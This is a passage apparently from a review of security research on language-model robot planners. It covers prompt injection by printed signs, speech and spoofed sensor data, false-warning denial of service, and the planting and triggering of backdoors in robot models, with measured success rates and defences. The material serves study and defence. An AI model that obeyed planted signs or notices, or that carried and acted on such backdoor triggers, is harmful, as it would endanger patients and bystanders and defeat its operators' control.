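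Operators who can't retrain a model can add safety rules to its system prompt. Lu and colleagues added the same paragraph of rules to all 20 models they tested, then measured how often each accepted plain harmful orders. GPT-4 Turbo's acceptance fell from 97% to 9%, while its success on harmless tasks fell only from 100% to 95%. GPT-4o's acceptance fell from 90% to zero, but its success on harmless tasks also fell, from 97% to 14%. Gemma-2-9B still accepted 93% of the harmful orders. Because the effect varies so much between models, an operator has to test the rules on the exact model in use.

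A safety prompt that blocks plainly worded harmful orders may still fail against an attack. Huang, Yang and colleagues gave every planner in their main comparison the prompt-based safeguard from POEX, and more than 80% of Blindfold's orders still got through on all eight models. Nakao and Takemoto found that a safety reminder made the least safe hospital planners only modestly safer.

### Classifiers around the model

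A classifier is a separate model that labels an order or a plan as safe or unsafe. It leaves the planner unchanged, so an operator can add one to a commercial model. Wang and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 Vision, a general content filter, and EMBGuard, which is built for robots. The table gives results with the GPT-4o planner, averaged over the five attacks. The last column comes from a separate set of harmless household orders.

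| What the classifier reads | Attacks it missed | Attacks that ended in simulated harm | Harmless orders it blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier | n/a | 48% | n/a |
| Llama Guard: order | 40% | 20% | 3% |
| Llama Guard: order and camera image | 54% | 29% | 2% |
| Llama Guard: plan | 44% | 21% | 22% |
| Llama Guard: plan and camera image | 66% | 34% | 12% |
| EMBGuard: plan | 38% | 20% | 31% |
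| EMBGuard: plan and camera image | 66% | 31% | 19% |

Having Llama Guard read only the order is worthwhile because it more than halves the harm and blocks few legitimate orders. Both classifiers add less than a second per task. But one attack in five still ends in harm, which is far too many for a robot that handles medicine. RoboSafe, which checks each action before the robot takes it, cut harm to 6% but blocked 91% of harmless orders, so a more aggressive system isn't necessarily better.

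Both classifiers missed more attacks when they were also given the camera image. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary household scenery weakens the effect of warning signs in the text. The classifiers also raised fewer false alarms, so the image may simply have made them more likely to answer "safe". A stricter threshold might catch some of the missed attacks, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would.

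*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) also points out that defences tend to work best on the attacks their designers had in mind. On the 90 RoboJailBench scenes, RoboGuard, which checks the plan, lowered RoboPAIR's success rate from 81% to 31%, but conceptual deception still succeeded 94% of the time. An earlier version of Llama Guard reduced the share of Blindfold's orders that got through only from 93% to 86%. To catch the rest, a classifier would have to work out the combined effect of the ordinary steps.

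Sometimes the wording of an order doesn't show whether it is harmful. Suppose the porter tells the delivery robot to take the box in drawer 2 to the patient in bed 3. The order is routine if the box holds that patient's tablets, but it could kill someone if the box holds another patient's. A classifier that sees only the order must either block a normal delivery or risk allowing a poisoning. The pharmacy's records show whose tablets are in the box, which neither the order nor a photograph of the closed drawer reveals.

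## How prompt injection reaches a robot through signs, speech and sensors

When the notice by Station 101 diverts the medicine, the nurse's order is legitimate and the instruction planted on the notice is harmless in itself, so refusal training and harm classifiers are unlikely to stop the attack.

### From a label to a motor command

Dorzhiev built the whole path from printed text to wheel movement around a simulated TurtleBot3, a small research robot that runs ROS 2. It has five steps:

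1. The camera captures an image that contains a label.
2. Optical character recognition (OCR) software turns the lettering into a string of text.
3. ROS 2 carries the string to the control program, which puts it in the part of the prompt where a user's message would normally go.
4. The language model reads the prompt and returns a short action name, such as `MOVE_ZONE_B`.
5. Ordinary code looks up the speed for that action and sends it to the motors.

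By step 4, nothing in the prompt shows that the words came from a box rather than a person. Speech reaches the prompt the same way, through a speech recogniser instead of OCR software.

Planners built on vision-language models don't need OCR. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, describe such a model as

y = f_l(f_v(I), f_t(p))

Here I is the camera image and p is the written prompt. The function f_v converts the image, and f_t the prompt, into numbers of the same kind, which the language model f_l combines into a decision, y. A sign can change the decision without being converted to text, so a filter that scans text would miss it.

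Developers can mark which parts of a prompt are data. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) explains that chat software labels each message with a role, such as "user" or "tool", and that well-written software prevents a message from changing its own role. But the software then joins all the messages into one string, and only the model's training makes it treat the roles differently. Role labels also can't separate the parts of a photograph. A camera image can contain both a genuine "wet floor" sign and a hostile notice, and the robot should heed only the genuine sign.

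### Signs aimed at drones and vehicles

The attacker in the CHAI experiments knows the system prompt, can query the model beforehand and can display a sign where the camera will see it, but can't tamper with the robot or its software. A separate LLM generates short phrases, and an optimisation program selects a phrase and its colours so that one sign works across many views of a scene.

Burbano and colleagues tested this attack on a drone choosing a rooftop for an emergency landing, on the driving system DriveLM, and on CloudTrack, which follows an object from the air by matching it to a description. The table gives the share of test images on which the model made the decision the attacker wanted. None of the test images were used in the optimisation.

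| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Aerial tracking | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |

InternVL2.5 made the attacker's choice in a third of the driving images without a sign, and the sign added only about 18 percentage points. GPT-4o almost never made that choice without a sign, so the sign caused nearly all of its failures. Burbano and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o's better reading, which suggests that a model can become easier to attack as its reading improves.

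The wording of the signs mattered more than their appearance. In the landing task with GPT-4o, poorly chosen words in optimised colours worked 6% of the time, well-chosen phrases in plain colours worked 26% of the time, and the full method worked 73% of the time. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also changed driving decisions, so an attacker could choose a language that bystanders are unlikely to read.

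The landing task also ran as a continuous flight in a simulator. Without a sign, the drone always landed on the clear roof. With a sign marking the debris-covered roof as safe, it landed on that roof in 92% of runs, even though the drone's height and angle and the lighting kept changing. This is stronger evidence than the results in the table because it measures completed landings rather than single decisions.

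In a physical test, the researchers blocked a small robotic car's path with another robot and put up a printed sign telling the car to proceed. GPT-4o chose to proceed 4% of the time without the sign, 88% with the sign on the obstacle and 93% with the sign beside the path. InternVL's rates were 17%, 54% and 42%. These rates seem to count decisions made from photographs, not collisions.

In its explanations, GPT-4o identified the other robot and the risk that moving forward could cause a collision, but then treated the sign as evidence that the way was safe. Better obstacle detection wouldn't have prevented this error, because the model had already detected the obstacle.

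Some of these attacks contain no instructions. The sign on the debris-covered roof is a false statement about the roof. In the tracking task, lettering on a civilian car led CloudTrack to identify it as a police car. Strictly speaking, these two attacks are context poisoning, although Burbano and colleagues call all of the attacks prompt injection. The difference matters when choosing a defence.

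### Notes beside a robot arm

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, photographed a robot arm's table with a printed note on it. The planner received the photograph and an order to put a fruit in the blue basket. It named the item and basket it chose, but the arm didn't move. The researchers tested 20 hostile notes and one neutral note with three table layouts, three versions of the order and three models. They ran every combination 10 times, for a total of 5,670 trials.

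They also checked whether the model's stated reasoning mentioned the note. Because 99.9% of successful attacks did mention it, the ASR for plans splits almost exactly into two factors:

ASR = P(mentions the note) × P(complies, given that it mentions the note)

| Model | Mentioned the note | Complied after mentioning it | ASR (plans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 76.7% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 56.4% | 29.4% |
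| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.2% | 20.7% | 5.0% |

GPT-4o and Gemini have similar success rates for different reasons. GPT-4o mentioned the note less often, but usually followed it when it did. Qwen did better on both counts. However, the reply format put the reasoning after the choice of basket, so the reasoning may be a justification of a choice the model had already made.

The averages also combine notes that never worked with notes that nearly always did. Plain labels, such as one naming a basket as the default for fruit, failed in every trial. Notes written to look like a system update, an operator's override or a safety rule succeeded 57% to 80% of the time with GPT-4o and Gemini, but no more than 13% of the time with Qwen. The neutral note never produced an attacker's plan.

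Attacks on Gemini succeeded 41% of the time when the operator stated the complete sorting rule, compared with 21% when the order named only the destination. Notes that rewrote the rule sometimes worked against the fuller order, though they never worked against the shorter ones. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that a stated rule gives the note something to overwrite.

### Five models and three hostile labels

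Dorzhiev tested a wider range of models with three versions of the hostile label. A *direct override* told the model to ignore its earlier instructions. A *fake system line* put the new order after a line break, made to look like a system message. *Fake template marks* surrounded the order with imitations of the markers that some chat software places around instructions. Each figure is the percentage of 100 runs in which the model sent the simulated robot towards the wrong zone.

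| Model | Parameters | Direct override | Fake system line | Fake template marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3n-E4B | about 4 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 7 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 99% | 93% | 61% |

Resistance doesn't rise steadily with model size. Dorzhiev suspects that Qwen and the smaller Llama learned to reject phrases about ignoring instructions, but not orders on labels in general. The models also differ in training and hosting company, so the study can't rule out some effect of size.

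Dorzhiev recommends at least 100 runs per condition, because the attack success rate against DeepSeek was 100% after five runs but 61% after 100. The true rate is probably higher than 61%, since about 15 of the 100 runs timed out and counted as failed attacks. Testing more wordings would have been even more useful than adding runs, because attacks on two of the models went from 0% to 100% success when only the label's wording changed. A robot that resists one hostile label may therefore have no general resistance.

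Spoken versions of the three attacks succeeded against DeepSeek in 89 of 90 runs. Unclear audio evidently offers little protection, since the model identified the intended destination even when the speech recogniser transcribed one attack with a word error rate of 92%.

### Spread between robots

Nagaraja and colleagues attacked household robots, Alice and Bob, that share one call to GPT-4o-mini, in which Alice's observations always come first. The researchers added a false kitchen notice to one robot's observations, stating that a mug and an egg were contaminated and that the robots should break them.

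Bob took part in the breaking in all five runs when the notice was in Alice's observations, although his own observations were clean. Alice never took part when the notice was in Bob's observations. In a team of three, a notice given to the first robot affected each of the others in three runs out of five, while a notice given to the last robot affected neither of the others. Nagaraja and colleagues attribute this to the order of the text, because the model has already chosen Alice's action by the time it reaches Bob's notice.

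One robot may therefore read the notice and another misbehave. When Alice's observations were poisoned, Bob carried out an average of 2.0 harmful actions per run and Alice 0.6. In 13 of 30 multi-robot attack runs, the team completed both the household task and the attacker's goal, so a monitor that checked only whether the food had reached the fridge would have reported success.

Giving each robot its own model call stopped most of the spread. Bob's participation fell from three runs in five to none, but Alice still obeyed the notice in her own observations. The robots still shared a memory, and after trying many variations, the researchers found a notice that spread through that memory by presenting the harmful act as a way to protect Bob's task. Bob acted on this notice in one run of five.

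These results all come from one model in one simulated kitchen, and the researchers inserted the text directly into the observations, so no camera had to read it. The percentages are very rough because each condition had only five runs. The same shared-call test gave 100% in one phase of the study and 60% in another. The one-way spread has a clearer mechanism, and it is a good reason to put the robots most exposed to strangers last in any shared prompt.

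### False warnings that keep a robot stopped

An attacker may only want the robot to stop working. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) stopped a simulated home robot with false safety warnings of a few words, which a hidden loudspeaker could play. The robot receives a picture of a room, a transcript of what its microphone has heard, and a task, then chooses one of 25 actions. Steinberg and Gal tested four models and measured how often each chose to stop.

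| Model | One warning | Same warning three times | Three different warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 74% | 80% | 98% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 65% | 59% | 96% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 70% | 43% | 90% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 38% | 29% | 79% |

Repeating a warning often made it less effective, while different warnings reinforced each other. Steinberg and Gal think the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of the same emergency. The warnings aren't independent, though, because they all come from one attacker. Warnings about things the camera could check, such as a spill on the floor, rarely worked. Warnings about an overheating motor worked more often, probably because a camera can't see overheating.

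The attack doesn't depend on refusal training. A version of Qwen with its safety training removed stopped about as often as the original (14.5% against 13.8% across all conditions).

They also tried six defensive system prompts. One told the model to treat all audio as unreliable. Against the five most effective warnings, it cut the average rate of stopping from 68% to 12%, but all four models then responded to fewer than 7% of genuine spoken hazards. If a true warning and a false one produce the same transcript, a rule based only on the transcript must treat them alike. Another prompt told the model to obey only registered voices. The average was still 58%, which is unsurprising because a transcript doesn't contain a voice.

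A robot can also lose time without stopping. When the prompt told Qwen to distrust audio, it stopped in only 10% of attacks, but in another 88% it spent its turn acknowledging the warning. Steinberg and Gal count both as disruption, for a total of 98%. However, Qwen often behaved this way under that prompt even without an attack, and they calculate that the attack added only 31.5 percentage points.

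These experiments measured choices of action, not the movements of a real robot. The warnings also don't fit neatly into the categories. "Stop" is an order and "the motor is overheating" is a claim, but a hospital would want its robot to take either one seriously, even from a stranger.

### False range readings

Dorzhiev's range-sensor attack relies only on context poisoning. The attacker's program publishes fake LiDAR readings on the robot's ROS 2 network. A text description of these readings then goes into the system prompt, which has more authority than the user's message.

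DeepSeek-V4-Flash did what the attacker wanted in all 90 runs. It turned left when the readings showed an obstacle ahead, and stopped when they showed obstacles on every side. It also stopped when they showed obstacles in seven directions but a clear way ahead.

A 100% success rate means something different here than it does for a hostile label, because turning away from a reported obstacle is correct behaviour. Dorzhiev says the result was to be expected, since the controller can't compare one sensor with another. The test covered one model and had no live sensor data competing with the invented readings. It shows that the planner acts on the range data it receives, but not that a better planner would have rejected the invented readings.

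### Filtering and marking what comes in

Dorzhiev also built a filter for labels and speech. Its rules immediately block any text that names both zones, and send other text containing suspicious words or imitation system messages to a second language model to judge. The filter stopped every known attack pattern and none of 20 harmless commands.

It did less well on 19 disguised labels, which sent the robot to the wrong zone in 58 of 570 attempts (10.2%). All of the successes came from two labels, one that used synonyms missing from the word list and one that broke up the command with hyphens. Three more labels passed the filter, but the planner didn't follow them. In every successful attempt, the rules hadn't flagged the text, so it never reached the second model.

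The filter relies heavily on its rule about naming both zones, which accounts for 11 of the 14 labels it blocked. A simpler version of the rules let through 52.6% of attempts. But "take the box from zone A to zone B" is an ordinary order, and the 20 harmless commands each named only one zone, so they did not test the rule on such orders. A real warehouse would probably have to drop the rule or accept many false alarms. The filter missed the false range readings because it checks only the user's part of the prompt.

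Samarakoon and colleagues compared three other defences on their table-top notes. The figures are ASRs for plans.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Warning in the prompt to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Second call that checks the plan against the order | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Painting over all text in the image | 0% | 0% | 0% |

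The warning takes almost no effort to add and is worth including, but it has to be tested on the model in use. GPT-4o still obeyed two of the notes every time, even with the full sorting rule in the order. Painting over the text worked perfectly, but the task never required the robot to read. A delivery robot with the same defence couldn't read door signs or package labels. Nobody had rewritten the notes to defeat these defences, so the low figures are weak evidence of how well they would work against a determined attacker.

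In *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2025) combined several defenses on a GPT-4o robot searching for a red can. They used a structured prompt to tell the model that the human instruction might come from an attacker and to have it output whether it did. The system also stores the last commands and their results, and a rule rejects forward moves that would end too close to an obstacle. The attacks in the study arrived as human instructions, so they resemble forged orders more than planted signs.

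The reported 30.8% overall improvement averages relative changes in quite different things, including detection, mission performance and computing cost, so it does not mean that successful attacks fell by 30.8%. The model flagged only 30% of openly harmful instructions and 32% of those that quietly changed the goal. Without an attack, the robot's mission score was 0.50. The defences raised the score from 0.22 to 0.50 for openly harmful instructions, but only from 0.13 to 0.23 for changed goals. The rule about obstacles may explain the gap. It can stop a robot from driving into a wall even if the model misses the attack, but it would not stop the robot from turning away from the red can, because that is physically safe. A small trial on a real robot also showed gains.

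### Training models to rank their sources

A model can also learn to follow instructions only from trusted parts of its prompt. Chen and colleagues fine-tune it on pairs of inputs, one clean and one with an injected instruction, and aim for this:

π_ideal(answer | injected input) = π_original(answer | clean input)

Here π is the probability a model gives to each possible answer. The ideal model responds to the injected input exactly as the original model responds to the clean input. An earlier method, Meta-SecAlign, kept the new model close to the original model's behaviour on the *injected* input, where the original model goes wrong. Chen and colleagues also train on much stronger attacks, found by searching through up to 240 attempts for each example.

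They tested the trained model on AgentDojo, a set of tasks for software agents, using an adaptive attack that could make 800 attempts per task. The attack succeeded on 8.8% of tasks, compared with 78.8% for Meta-SecAlign and 81.3% for the original model. Performance on ordinary tasks stayed about the same. The training helped even when the injected instruction resembled the real task, as when both concerned a patient's diagnosis. In 481 such cases, attacks succeeded 12.3% of the time, compared with 55.1% for Meta-SecAlign.

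This looks like the most promising way to make the model itself more resistant, but nobody in the study tested it on a robot. It also assumes that someone has already labelled each input as trusted or untrusted, which is simple for an email but hard for a microphone in a hospital ward. Chen and colleagues explicitly exclude two cases that a robot reading signs faces, one where the model has to work out for itself whether to trust a source and one where it should follow some instructions in the data.

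### Authenticating messages and voices

ROS 2 has a security extension, SROS2, that can authenticate and encrypt messages between components. When it is switched on, unauthorised programs can't publish range readings, so Dorzhiev's LiDAR attack loses the route it depends on. It also makes traffic on the robot's own network harder to intercept or alter. Operators should switch it on in any case, because without it an attacker on the network could command the motors directly.

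Authentication confirms which component sent a message, but it can't confirm that the content is true. A genuine camera that photographs a hostile notice will send an authenticated picture of it. A program allowed to publish range readings can still publish false ones if an attacker takes it over.

Steinberg and Gal recommend verifying speakers before their words reach the model, though they haven't tested this. Verification suits orders better than warnings, because a visitor who shouts that a child is in the way won't have a registered voice. Burbano and colleagues object that authentication needs a known group of trusted people, which a street or a disaster zone doesn't have. Their objection is weaker in a hospital ward, which is closer to having such a group.

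### When the false content is a plausible fact

Most input defences do little against a false notice stating only that Station 101 has moved to the storeroom, because a real notice could contain the same message.

| Defence | Can it help against a plausible false fact? |
|---|---|
| Filters for hostile wording | No. The wording is ordinary. |
| Prompt warnings and role labels | No, unless the model also disregards true facts from the same source. |
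| Training to rank instruction sources | No. It settles who may give orders, and a fact isn't an order. |
| Separate model calls | Not for the robot that reads it. They can keep it from other robots, unless these share a memory. |
| Structured prompts with state tracking | Only if the claim contradicts something the robot has stored. |
| Masking text in images | Yes for signs, but it removes true notices as well. It does nothing about speech or range readings. |
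| Authenticated ROS 2 messages | Yes for readings forged by an unauthorised program. No for a false sign or warning that a real sensor picks up. |

Dorzhiev's filter blocked three labels that relied on misleading context, including one claiming that a package had been moved to the other zone. It blocked them because they named both zones, so it would also have blocked a true statement in the same words.

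The robot needs a second source of information that the attacker doesn't control. It could check the hospital's own records to see whether Station 101 has moved, or a temperature sensor to see whether the motor is overheating. None of these studies measured how well such checks work.

While the robot checks a disputed destination, it can hold the package and ask a member of staff. If it hears a shouted warning, it should probably stop before checking, because a false alarm delays the robot by a few minutes, while ignoring a real one could injure somebody. An attacker with a loudspeaker can exploit this policy to keep stopping the robot, so staff also need a way to find out who keeps raising the alarm.

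## How a backdoor is planted in a robot's model and what sets it off

A backdoor attacker does most of the work before the hospital has the model, and may never go near the robot. By contrast, a hostile notice or a false warning has to reach the robot while it is working, and staff can end the attack by finding the source.

### Two stages and two aims

The first stage, the compromise, can happen anywhere between the training data and the delivered software. In the April 2026 experiment by Xie and Wei-Kocsis, the attacker publishes a poisoned adapter and a company loads it into its planner. In *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?* (2024), Jiao, Xie and colleagues consider an attacker who publishes a whole fine-tuned model. People have a good reason to download such a model, because fine-tuning on clean data raised GPT-3.5's accuracy at choosing a lane on a simulated highway from 69% to 100%.

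Other attackers need less access. Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *State Backdoor*, assume that the attacker only tampers with recorded demonstrations in a dataset, without knowing which model somebody will train on them. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *TrojanRobot*, have the attacker supply one component of the robot's software. One of their versions hides the malicious rule in that component's fixed system prompt, so a hospital that inspected only the weights would miss it. (That version stretches the term "backdoor", because the model itself is unaltered.)

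The second stage begins when the trigger appears in the robot's input. Some attackers can arrange this themselves, while others, like the one in the ROS 2 experiment, have to rely on somebody else.

The attacker has two aims, reliable activation and normal clean performance. Without the first, the attack rarely happens, and without the second, nobody installs the model. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, express both as a single training objective, which in slightly simplified notation is:

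minimise over θ: −E_clean[log f_θ(a | x)] − E_poisoned[log f_θ(a* | x*)]

Here θ is the model's weights, x is an ordinary input (a camera image and an instruction) and a is the correct action. The input x* contains the trigger, and a* is the action the attacker wants. f_θ is the probability the model assigns to an action, and E is an average over the training examples. Each term shrinks as the probability of its action approaches 1, so training pushes the model towards the correct action on clean inputs and the attacker's action on triggered ones.

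The two terms conflict very little, because they apply to different inputs. Ordinary test deliveries measure only the first term.

An, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *FlowHijack*, removed each term in turn while training a backdoored VLA. Without the clean term, the robot completed none of its ordinary simulated tasks. Its ASR of 100% means little because the study counts any failed task as a successful attack. Without the backdoor term, the ASR was zero. With both terms, and a third that keeps the malicious movements at a normal speed, clean performance was at most 2.4 percentage points below the original model's and sometimes above it. The ASR ranged from 64% to 100% across four sets of tasks.

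### Why the command format decides whether the robot moves

Xie and Wei-Kocsis trained poisoned adapters for four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, DeepSeek and Mistral families. The trigger was the phrase "robot car". The backdoored system moved forward when a user told it to move the car forward, but turned left when told to move the robot car forward. They counted an attempt as successful only if the robot turned left when the user had asked for something else.

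Poisoning only the model's verbal reasoning did not reliably change what the robot did. The trigger made the model state the wrong move in plain language, but the control program needs a JSON command, so the software prompted the model again for one. This second answer matched the user's original order.

The version of the backdoor that worked linked the trigger phrase directly to a JSON command containing the speed and turning rate for a left turn. The attack succeeded about 83% of the time, and performance on inputs without the phrase was above 93%.

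The command format matters because the control program reads only commands in that format. The malicious command told the robot to turn left, a routine movement, and had the right fields and ordinary values, so nothing in it would make the program reject it.

Poisoned reasoning can still be harmful. Jiao and colleagues poisoned the reasoning and the final decision in the same answer, and their word trigger then worked every time in two driving tests. In an example from their scene attack, the model justifies accelerating with an invented law about grey bins in the road. The ROS 2 system separated the reasoning from the command by using a second prompt to ask for the command. If that prompt had contained only the poisoned sentence, and not the user's order, the robot would presumably have turned left. Xie and Wei-Kocsis give no success rate for the reasoning attack and say only that the behaviour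 did not carry through reliably, so it may have worked some of the time.

An unusual command format gives an operator little protection. An adapter must write commands in the robot's format to be useful, so an attacker who supplies a working one already knows the format.

The experiment used a second LLM as a verifier and ran on both a simple simulator, Turtlesim, and a small physical robot car. The 83% figure combines results from the simulator and the car, so it doesn't show whether the attack was less reliable on the car.

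### Words, scenes and stored notes

The trigger determines who can start the attack. To make one particular delivery go wrong, an attacker needs a trigger that nobody else will produce, while an attacker with no way into the hospital has to rely on staff to produce the trigger unknowingly.

BALD, a set of attacks that Jiao and colleagues designed, includes a word attack whose trigger is a rare phrase, rather than one that any user might say, such as "robot car". The attacker therefore has to break into the running system and insert the phrase into the prompt. The attack changed the driving decision in 100% of tests with GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. This result is less alarming than it looks, because an attacker who can edit the prompt could often just change the command.

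BALD's scene attack needs no access to the software. In one version, a grey rubbish bin in the road triggers a decision to accelerate towards it. Anyone who puts out such a bin can trigger the attack, not just the attacker. The scene attack succeeded between 36% and 100% of the time across the three models and two driving tests.

When the trigger is a scene, the backdoor can also go off in similar scenes. An early version of the attack on GPT-3.5 went off in 96% of scenes that resembled the trigger but weren't meant to activate it. After the researchers trained the model to tell them apart, that rate fell to 12%, but the attack success rate also fell, from 94% to 78%. A household version used any task in the kitchen as its trigger. When someone asked the simulated robot to wash the dishes, it put a knife on the bed. Six of the ten standard test tasks involved the kitchen, so a real family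 would probably notice the robot misbehaving within a day.

The third BALD attack uses a poisoned knowledge base. Some planners look up stored notes about similar situations before they decide. The attacker adds an accurate note that describes a particular scene, such as a red Mazda with its hazard lights on, and includes the trigger word. When the robot encounters that scene, the software retrieves the note, and the trigger word activates the backdoor. Checking the note's facts would not reveal the attack, and the scene itself is harmless. The attack needs both the note and the altered model.

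This design lets the attacker pick a new target after delivery by adding another note, but the attack depends heavily on the software retrieving that note. With the Mazda scene, the attack on GPT-3.5 succeeded every time. With a note about a grey bin, a much more common object, the software retrieved the poisoned note only 35.5% of the time. Every retrieval activated the backdoor, so the attack also succeeded 35.5% of the time.

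All of the BALD results come from simulators or written descriptions of scenes, and the three models are several generations old. These results are good evidence that these kinds of trigger can work, but weak evidence of how often they would work on a current robot.

### Objects, poses and the ground underfoot

Wang and colleagues used everyday objects as triggers for a robot arm, including a yellow CD, a blue block and a pen. With the trigger in view, an arm told to put rubbish in the bin tried to put the bin in the rubbish. An attacker can leave a pen on a table without arousing suspicion, but in a place like a hospital, someone else could also leave one there and set off the backdoor by accident.

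Some of the triggers in FlowHijack are even more ordinary, such as a person wearing a watch. A nurse could set off that backdoor all day without knowing it, and people would soon notice the robot's failures. An upside-down cup is a more selective trigger. The simulated robot failed in nearly every test with the cup upside down, but in only about 10% of tests with it upright or on its side.

BackdoorVLA, the attack introduced in *AttackVLA*, uses two triggers together, a visible object and a word in the instruction. On a real arm, the researchers used a blue cube and the word "magic" between asterisks. The arm's normal task was to put a blue cup on a plate, but with both triggers present it was supposed to put a piece of fried chicken in the rubbish. The two triggers are unlikely to appear together by accident, but the attacker needs access to both the table and the instruction. In simulation,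 the combination was also less reliable than the word alone. Models trained with both triggers did what the attacker wanted 58% of the time, compared with 67% for only the word and 46% for only the object.

In *State Backdoor*, the trigger is the position of the arm's joints when a task begins. Guo and colleagues imagine a maintenance technician setting this position during routine calibration. The researchers searched for a pose close enough to the normal one that a person looking at the arm wouldn't notice the difference. A filter that checks camera images wouldn't detect the trigger either. However, careless calibration could presumably also produce a pose that close to normal.

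The same method has a proposed legitimate use. The owner of a dataset could plant a pose trigger in it, then check whether someone else's robot had been trained on the data. But a robot trained on that data would still carry the hidden response.

In *STEPTRIGGER*, Zhang, Obidov and Yang (2026) used the forces on a simulated robot dog's feet as the trigger. When the dog walks over a dense patch of small stones, the unusual forces activate the backdoor, and the planner picks a destination near a blue cylinder that stands in for a person. Bumping into a wall or stopping suddenly also produces unusual forces, so they trained the planner to ignore those events.

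In tests on recorded situations, the planner chose the attacker's destination in 61 of 80 cases on the stones (76%), 6 of 80 cases with other unusual contact (7.5%), and 1 of 80 normal cases. These figures measure decisions, not completed walks. Zhang, Obidov and Yang point out that a robot consults its planner several times while crossing the patch, so the chance of activation per crossing could be higher than 76%. Repeated contact also makes accidental activation more likely. If each misleading bump has a 7.5% chance of setting off the backdoor, independently of the others, ten bumps have a 54% chance of setting it off at least once.

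| Trigger | Who can produce it | Could an innocent person set it off? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phrase in an order | Any user | Yes, routinely |
| Rare phrase in the prompt | Someone with access to the running software | Very unlikely |
| Scene | Anyone who can rearrange the surroundings | Yes, and a similar scene may be enough |
| Accurate note containing the trigger word | Someone who can add to the knowledge base | Yes, by creating the scene that retrieves the note |
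| Everyday object | Anyone who can put it in front of the camera | Yes |
| Object and unusual word together | Someone with access to both the scene and the instruction | Very unlikely |
| Arm's starting pose | A technician or someone else who can set the joints | Possibly, through poor calibration |
| Foot contact | Anyone who can scatter stones on the route | Yes, by leaving rough material on the floor |

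The "cold-chain priority" backdoor in the delivery robot belongs in the first row, so the attacker can't choose which nurse sets it off or when.

### Choosing how the robot fails

Many VLA backdoors only make the robot fail, and a robot that suddenly moves the wrong way is likely to alarm people. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TrapVLA*, trained a single model to fail in four ways that look like ordinary clumsiness:

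- The gripper closes before it reaches the object.
- The gripper closes a set distance away from the correct grasping point.
- The gripper opens before it reaches the destination.
- The gripper releases the object a set distance away from the destination.

Each failure has its own trigger, a natural-sounding phrase at the start of the instruction. For example, "From the robot's perspective," makes the gripper close too early. A user could start an order with that phrase by chance, and a program that adds a standard opening to every order could use it every time. The attack counts as successful only if the gripper opens or closes near the point the attacker chose, which is a much stricter test than whether the task failed.

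This kind of backdoor is harder to train because the robot has to behave normally for most of the triggered task. In one example, the attack changed only 23 actions in the sequence. When OpenVLA-OFT was trained with the ordinary two-term objective and text triggers, the early-opening failure occurred in at most 1.7% of attempts. Adding a term that concentrates on the difference between the triggered and normal movements raised the rate to at least 95%. On another model, π0.5, the ordinary objective already produced all four failures at least 80% of the time, so the difficulty depends on how the model generates its movements.

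If a hospital robot with this backdoor dropped a blood sample a few centimetres short of the tray, staff would probably blame the gripper. A technician could recalibrate it, test the robot without the trigger phrase and find no fault.

### From simulators to physical robots

Simulations predict how some triggers will perform on real robots much better than others. The table includes TabVLA, an earlier attack that makes the gripper open. Li, Zhao and colleagues retested it.

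| Attack | Trigger | Simulated ASR | Physical ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojanRobot | Everyday object | 86–90% | 35–56% |
| TabVLA | Red dot in the image (simulated), blue cube (physical) | 94% | 20% |
| BackdoorVLA | Object and word | 48% | 50% |
| State Backdoor | Starting pose | 82–90% on three of four task sets | 90–98% |
| TrapVLA | Opening phrase | 81–99% | 93–100% |

The rows for TabVLA, BackdoorVLA and TrapVLA each compare the same type of model in both settings, though the tasks differ. The TrojanRobot figures are averages for its best versions.

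Attacks that rely only on the camera were much less effective on real robots. A real object looks different as the light and viewing angle change, and Wang and colleagues found that their attack failed at some camera angles. Guo and colleagues saw the same weakness when they tried other researchers' attacks on a low-cost SO-101 arm. TrojanRobot succeeded in 36% to 71% of trials, and BadVLA, another attack with a visible trigger, in 54% to 76%. Guo and colleagues had an interest in showing that their own attack was better, but the original TrojanRobot figures support their findings.

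A phrase or a set of joint angles gives the model nearly the same data every time, which probably explains why the last two attacks in the table stayed so reliable. If so, foot contact should be a somewhat less reliable trigger on a real robot dog than in simulation, because contact with real ground produces noisier data, but nobody has yet tested StepTrigger on a real one.

The physical figures also differ in what they count. *State Backdoor* counts any failed task with the trigger present as a successful attack, even though robot arms often fail without being attacked. On long tasks in the simulator, one backdoored model failed in 45.7% of runs with the trigger and 51.7% of runs without it, so its attack success rate of 45.7% is no evidence that the attack worked. The real arm usually succeeded from its normal pose and failed from the trigger pose, so the backdoor does seem to have had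 an effect. But the results don't include an unaltered model starting from the trigger pose, which would show how much of the effect came from the pose itself.

BackdoorVLA had to produce the attacker's whole sequence of movements, so its 50% was harder to achieve than making the robot simply fail half the time. But the backdoored arm completed only 60% of its normal tasks. A buyer might well reject a robot that performed so badly, whether or not the backdoor was the cause.

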